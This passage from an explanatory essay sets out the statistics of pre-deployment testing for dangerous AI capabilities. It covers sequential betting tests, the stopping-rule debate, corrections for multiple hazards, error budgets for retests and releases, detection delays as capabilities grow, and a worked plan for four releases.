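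Suppose a sceptic claims that a model's success rate is at least 1%. The evaluator starts with $1 and, before each trial, bets all her money that the model will fail, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. Each failure multiplies her money by 1/0.99, and a success leaves her with nothing. After 298 failures in a row she has just under $20, and after 299 she has $20.19.

If the sceptic is right, she cannot expect to make money from these bets. Ville's inequality then implies that her $1 has at most a 5% chance of *ever* growing to $20. She can therefore pass the model whenever she reaches $20 and keep the chance of a false pass within that limit. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) points out that this guarantee holds even if nobody knows her stopping rule.

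Ordinary confidence bounds lack this protection. Suppose an evaluator recalculates the 95% upper bound after every trial and passes the model as soon as the bound falls below 1%. That can happen at trial 299 with no successes, at trial 473 with one, or at trial 628 with two. Each of these would be a valid 5% test if it were the only one. But a model with a true success rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first point, a further 2.6% chance at the second and a further 1.8% chance at the third. The total is 9.3% (the separate figures are rounded). If the evaluator keeps testing indefinitely, the model is certain to pass eventually.

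If the evaluator bets everything on failure, one success leaves her with nothing, and she can never pass the model. She can bet more cautiously by multiplying her money after each trial by Wald's likelihood ratio for a 0.1% success rate over a 1% rate. A success then takes 90% of her money, and a run with no successes reaches $20 after 332 trials. If she puts 50 cents on each strategy, a run with no successes takes 313 trials, and she can still recover from a success.

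Betting also suits red teams, who choose each attack based on the result of the last. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, let an auditor bet against whichever group of inputs the system seems to handle worst, and sometimes reach a rigorous conclusion after as few as 20 observations. They distinguish the claim that this auditor's strategy will not uncover a failure from the claim that the system has no failure to uncover. A pass might support either, but the second claim follows only if the strategy would eventually find any failure that exists, so a weak red team can establish the first without giving much support to the second.

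### The dispute over stopping rules

Suppose two evaluators each see one success in 473 trials. One had planned exactly 473 trials. The other had planned to look at trial 299, pass the model if it had no successes, and otherwise continue to trial 473. On the evidential reading, their results are equally strong evidence, favouring a rate of 0.1% over 1% by 7 to 1. On the error-control reading, the results differ because a model with a true success rate of 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing the first test and a 7.6% chance of passing the second.

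Statisticians argued about this at a 1959 meeting recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). Leonard Savage, a Bayesian, held that the stopping rule is irrelevant once the data have been collected. Peter Armitage, a medical statistician, agreed that the stopping rule doesn't affect likelihood ratios but saw this as a flaw in them. He said that if someone deliberately stops when the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, anyone who doesn't know this will be misled.

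Savage replied with the example of an urn that contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Suppose he wants to convince people that it is mostly red, and keeps drawing, with replacement, until the likelihood ratio in favour of mostly red exceeds 10. This happens once he has drawn red three more times than black. If the urn is mostly black, his chance of ever getting there is only one in 27, so he will probably go on drawing forever. The same kind of limit protects the evaluator who bets against the sceptic.

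Armitage's worry is more serious when a hypothesis covers a range of values. Mayo (2025), in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (QRPs are questionable research practices), discusses a researcher who samples until an average differs from zero by two standard errors. This is certain to happen eventually even if the true value is zero. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would then give a low probability to values at or beyond zero, although zero is the true value. Similarly, at a gate, an evaluator with a uniform prior who keeps testing a model whose true rate is exactly 1% will eventually conclude that the rate is probably lower.

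A Bayesian can answer that her probabilities are right on average if her prior is right. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 models are dangerous and succeed in 1% of trials, while the other 500 are safe and never succeed. She tests each model until it succeeds or until her probability that it is dangerous falls below 5%, which happens after 293 trials without a success. All 500 safe models and about 26 dangerous ones pass, so 5% of the passing models are dangerous, as she expected. But if 900 of the models were dangerous and she still used a prior of 50%, 32% of the passing models would be dangerous.

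de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, make a similar point with simulations. They conclude that only someone whose prior adequately represents her beliefs can fully ignore the stopping rule. Most Bayesians use convenient default priors in practice, and the protection can then fail.

The error-control view has its own difficulty because it makes evidence depend on the experimenter's plans. According to Savage, Barnard once argued that these intentions are "locked up inside his head", where nobody judging the experiment can see them. By 1959, Barnard thought the stopping rule irrelevant only when the rival hypotheses are fully specified. Mayo says error statisticians should count the design a researcher followed, not what she might have been tempted to do after a different result. By that standard, an evaluator who honestly planned 473 trials keeps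 her 5% error rate.

For a deployment gate, publishing the plan before testing solves much of the problem. Bayesians also have a reason to want this. *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference* argues that even someone who ignores unobserved outcomes when interpreting data must consider them when choosing a test. A regulator choosing a gate should therefore care whether a persistent developer could exploit it. If the gate requires a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a 0.1% rate over a 1% rate, all three schools can use the result, and the developer gains little by choosing when to stop.

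### Several hazards

A developer may test the same model for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. If release requires a pass on every test, the chance of releasing a dangerous model does not grow with the number of tests. A model that is dangerous only in biology, for example, must still pass the biology test, which it does at most 5% of the time, and the other tests can only lower its chance of release. The evaluator therefore does not need to correct for the number of hazards.

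Requiring a model to pass on every hazard produces more false alarms. If the tests are independent, a model with a 0.1% success rate on each of five hazards has a 74% chance of passing one 299-trial test that allows no successes, but only a 22% chance of passing all five. With the 473-trial plan, which allows one success per hazard, the chance of passing all five is 65%. Plans that allow a success therefore become more valuable as the number of hazards grows.

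The developer needs a correction if it publishes a separate claim for each test the model passes, such as "the cyber capability is absent" (meaning rarer than 1%). If the true rate is exactly 1% for all five hazards, the chance of at least one false claim is 23%. The Bonferroni correction lowers each test's error rate to 1%, which raises the number of clean trials needed per hazard from 299 to 459. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give this correction and a less strict one due to R. J. Simes. If the developer commits to publishing the claims only when the model passes every test, it needs no correction, for the same reason that the gate needs none.

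A Bayesian would look at the total risk. Suppose she gives each of five hazards an even chance of being present, independently of the others. After 300 clean trials on each, the probability that any given hazard is present is 4.7%, but the probability that at least one is present is 21%. She might therefore demand more trials on each as the number of hazards grows, even though the gate's error rate has not changed.

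#### Milestones within one hazard

Evaluators often split a long task into milestones and start the model from a prepared position at each one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the meaning of a clean result then depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and the attacker can make 100 attempts in total. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the chance of finishing is about one in a million. If the attacker keeps all progress, the chance is 1.8%.

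They apply this to a record of ten failures at each of four milestones, and require 97.5% confidence that the chance of finishing is at most 1%. The record supports up to 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but only ten if the attacker keeps it. The calculation assumes that a model is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared positions. These tests cannot check that assumption.

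#### Hazards that are not on the list

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next trial will show a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. This chance can only fall as testers discover more kinds of failure, so an evaluator can bet that it has dropped below some level and stop testing when she has won enough. The method needs test tasks that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way.

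Li and colleagues tested the method on records of AI coding sessions. Getting the bound below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions, each with a correct label. When an AI model did most of the labelling and the testers checked a sample, they needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. A 10% chance of an unfamiliar coding failure may be tolerable, but the limit would have to be far lower for catastrophic hazards. The method also measures only how often new failures occur, without accounting for how much harm they do.

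### Retests and error budgets

A developer whose model fails may want to test it again, but repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts. Training five variants and releasing the first that passes carries the same risk if all five are dangerous.

E-values give a better way to continue testing the same model. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) show in *Safe Testing* that an evaluator can multiply the e-values from successive tests, even if she decided to run the second because of the result of the first. In betting terms, she carries her remaining money forward. Suppose she starts with $1 and needs to reach $20. If the first test leaves her with $4, the next has to multiply it by five, but if she has only ten cents left, it has to multiply it by 200.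 She may not discard the bad result and start again with a fresh dollar.

She should start each new version of a model with $1 rather than carry over her winnings from the previous version. Multiplying the e-values from two versions tests the claim that *both* are dangerous. Rejecting that claim would show only that at least one of them is safe, and that could be the old one.

If a developer makes ten dangerous releases and tests each once, with a 5% chance of a false pass each time, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. An error budget can keep this overall chance to 5% by allowing each release a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which takes 528 clean trials per release instead of 299.

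If nobody knows how many releases there will be, the developer can allow release number *j* an error rate of

5% / (*j*(*j* + 1)).

These rates never add up to more than 5%. The first release needs 368 clean trials, the tenth 766 and the hundredth 1,216, so even a long series is feasible for automated tests. Whether the 5% limit should cover a year, a developer or the whole industry is a policy choice. Under Neyman's long-run view, a constant 5% per release would be acceptable, but a regulator who fears a single catastrophe has reason to limit the total.

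Retests need limits too. A developer could reserve a 4% chance of a false pass for a model's first test and 1% for one retest, which would take 321 and 459 clean trials respectively. It should register in advance what counts as a faulty run, and someone who has not seen the scores should decide whether a fault occurred. Otherwise, the developer may look for faults only in the runs that went badly.

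### Capabilities that grow between tests

Error budgets account for chance errors in each test, but capabilities also change from one model to the next. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so a model may cross a threshold some time before anyone notices. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled this delay in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*.

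They place all dangers on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and assume that AI systems move up it by one unit per time step. Tests can miss a danger that is present but never report one that is absent. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. The tests have a sensitivity, *r*, at each level. If *r* is constant, the chance of detecting that a system at level *y* has crossed a threshold *y*\* is

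1 − *e*^(−*r*(*y* − *y*\*)).

A system exactly at the threshold escapes detection, and the chance of catching it rises as it moves further past. With a sensitivity of 2, the tests catch 86% of systems one unit beyond the threshold. With a sensitivity of 0.5, they catch 39%. Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 and compared several sets of tests:

| Tests | Average delay, if detected | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
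|---|---|---|
| Sensitive at every level | 0.5 steps | almost zero |
| A quarter as sensitive | 1.5 steps | just under 10% |
| Sensitive up to level 6, then very weak | just under 0.5 steps | about 10% |
| A quarter as sensitive up to level 6, then very weak | 1.27 steps | about 40% |

The last row has a shorter average delay than the second because the average leaves out the crossings that the tests never detect. A developer that reported only how quickly it had caught past problems could therefore make worse tests look better.

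Based on the model, Bova and colleagues also recommend dividing the testing budget between dangers near the current level and dangers beyond the threshold. If evaluators test only near the current level, their estimates fall further behind over time, and if they test only beyond the threshold, they get no warning that systems are approaching it. Bova and colleagues also recommend starting early, because a late start means building more tests in less time. They worry that competition will reduce spending on new tests just as the dangers become harder to detect.

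The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues explain that *r* is difficult to estimate for real evaluations. Using a single scale is also doubtful, since a model can improve at hacking without improving at biology. Their result still helps to explain long delays. Suppose a model's success rate triples with each generation, from 0.5% to 1.5% to 4.5%. A working 299-trial test would pass the 1.5% model only about 1% of the time and would almost never pass the 4.5% model. Long delays are therefore much more likely to come from poor elicitation or missing tests than from bad luck in the trials.

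### A plan for four releases

Suppose a developer expects to release four models in a year and tests each for five hazards, with a danger threshold of 1%. It wants at most a 5% chance that any dangerous model passes by luck during the year, so it allows 1.25% per release. Each hazard test can use the full 1.25%, because a model has to pass all five.

For each hazard, the evaluator starts with $1 and bets on a rate of 0.1% against 1%. The model passes when she reaches 1/0.0125, or $80. The developer can afford 1,000 trials per hazard, which gives this rule:

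| Successes | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0 | Pass at trial 485 |
| 1 | Pass at trial 740 |
| 2 | Pass at trial 996 |
| 3 | Stop, because the model cannot pass within 1,000 trials |

A model that never succeeds needs 2,425 trials across the five hazards. A model with a 0.1% success rate on every hazard has a 72% chance of passing all five tests, and one with a 0.01% rate almost always passes. A model with a 1% success rate on any hazard has a 1.2% chance of passing that hazard's test. Over four such releases, the chance that at least one passes every test is at most 4.6%. If a model does not pass, the developer assigns it the middle outcome of the three-outcome gate if its safeguards are good enough, and otherwise holds it.

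Before the year begins, the developer registers the tasks, the scoring, the trial limit and the definition of a faulty run. Bova and colleagues also suggest registering the results evaluators would expect if their current estimate of the danger were right, and those they would expect if it were too low. For example, the developer might predict that the next model will solve 20% of an easier set of tasks. A score of 50% would be a reason to look for missed capabilities even if the model passed the main test.

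If the developer changes a model after it fails, the new version counts as another release and uses another 1.25%. A fifth version has to wait for the next year's budget. The developer retests models already in use when someone finds a much better elicitation method, and if a model succeeds in those tests, the developer reconsiders the decision to release it.

The budget does not cover a flaw that all the tests share. For example, four dangerous models could all pass because of the same weak elicitation method. If the developer has a positive control, it therefore runs the control before each release and does not count a clean result from any test that fails to detect it.
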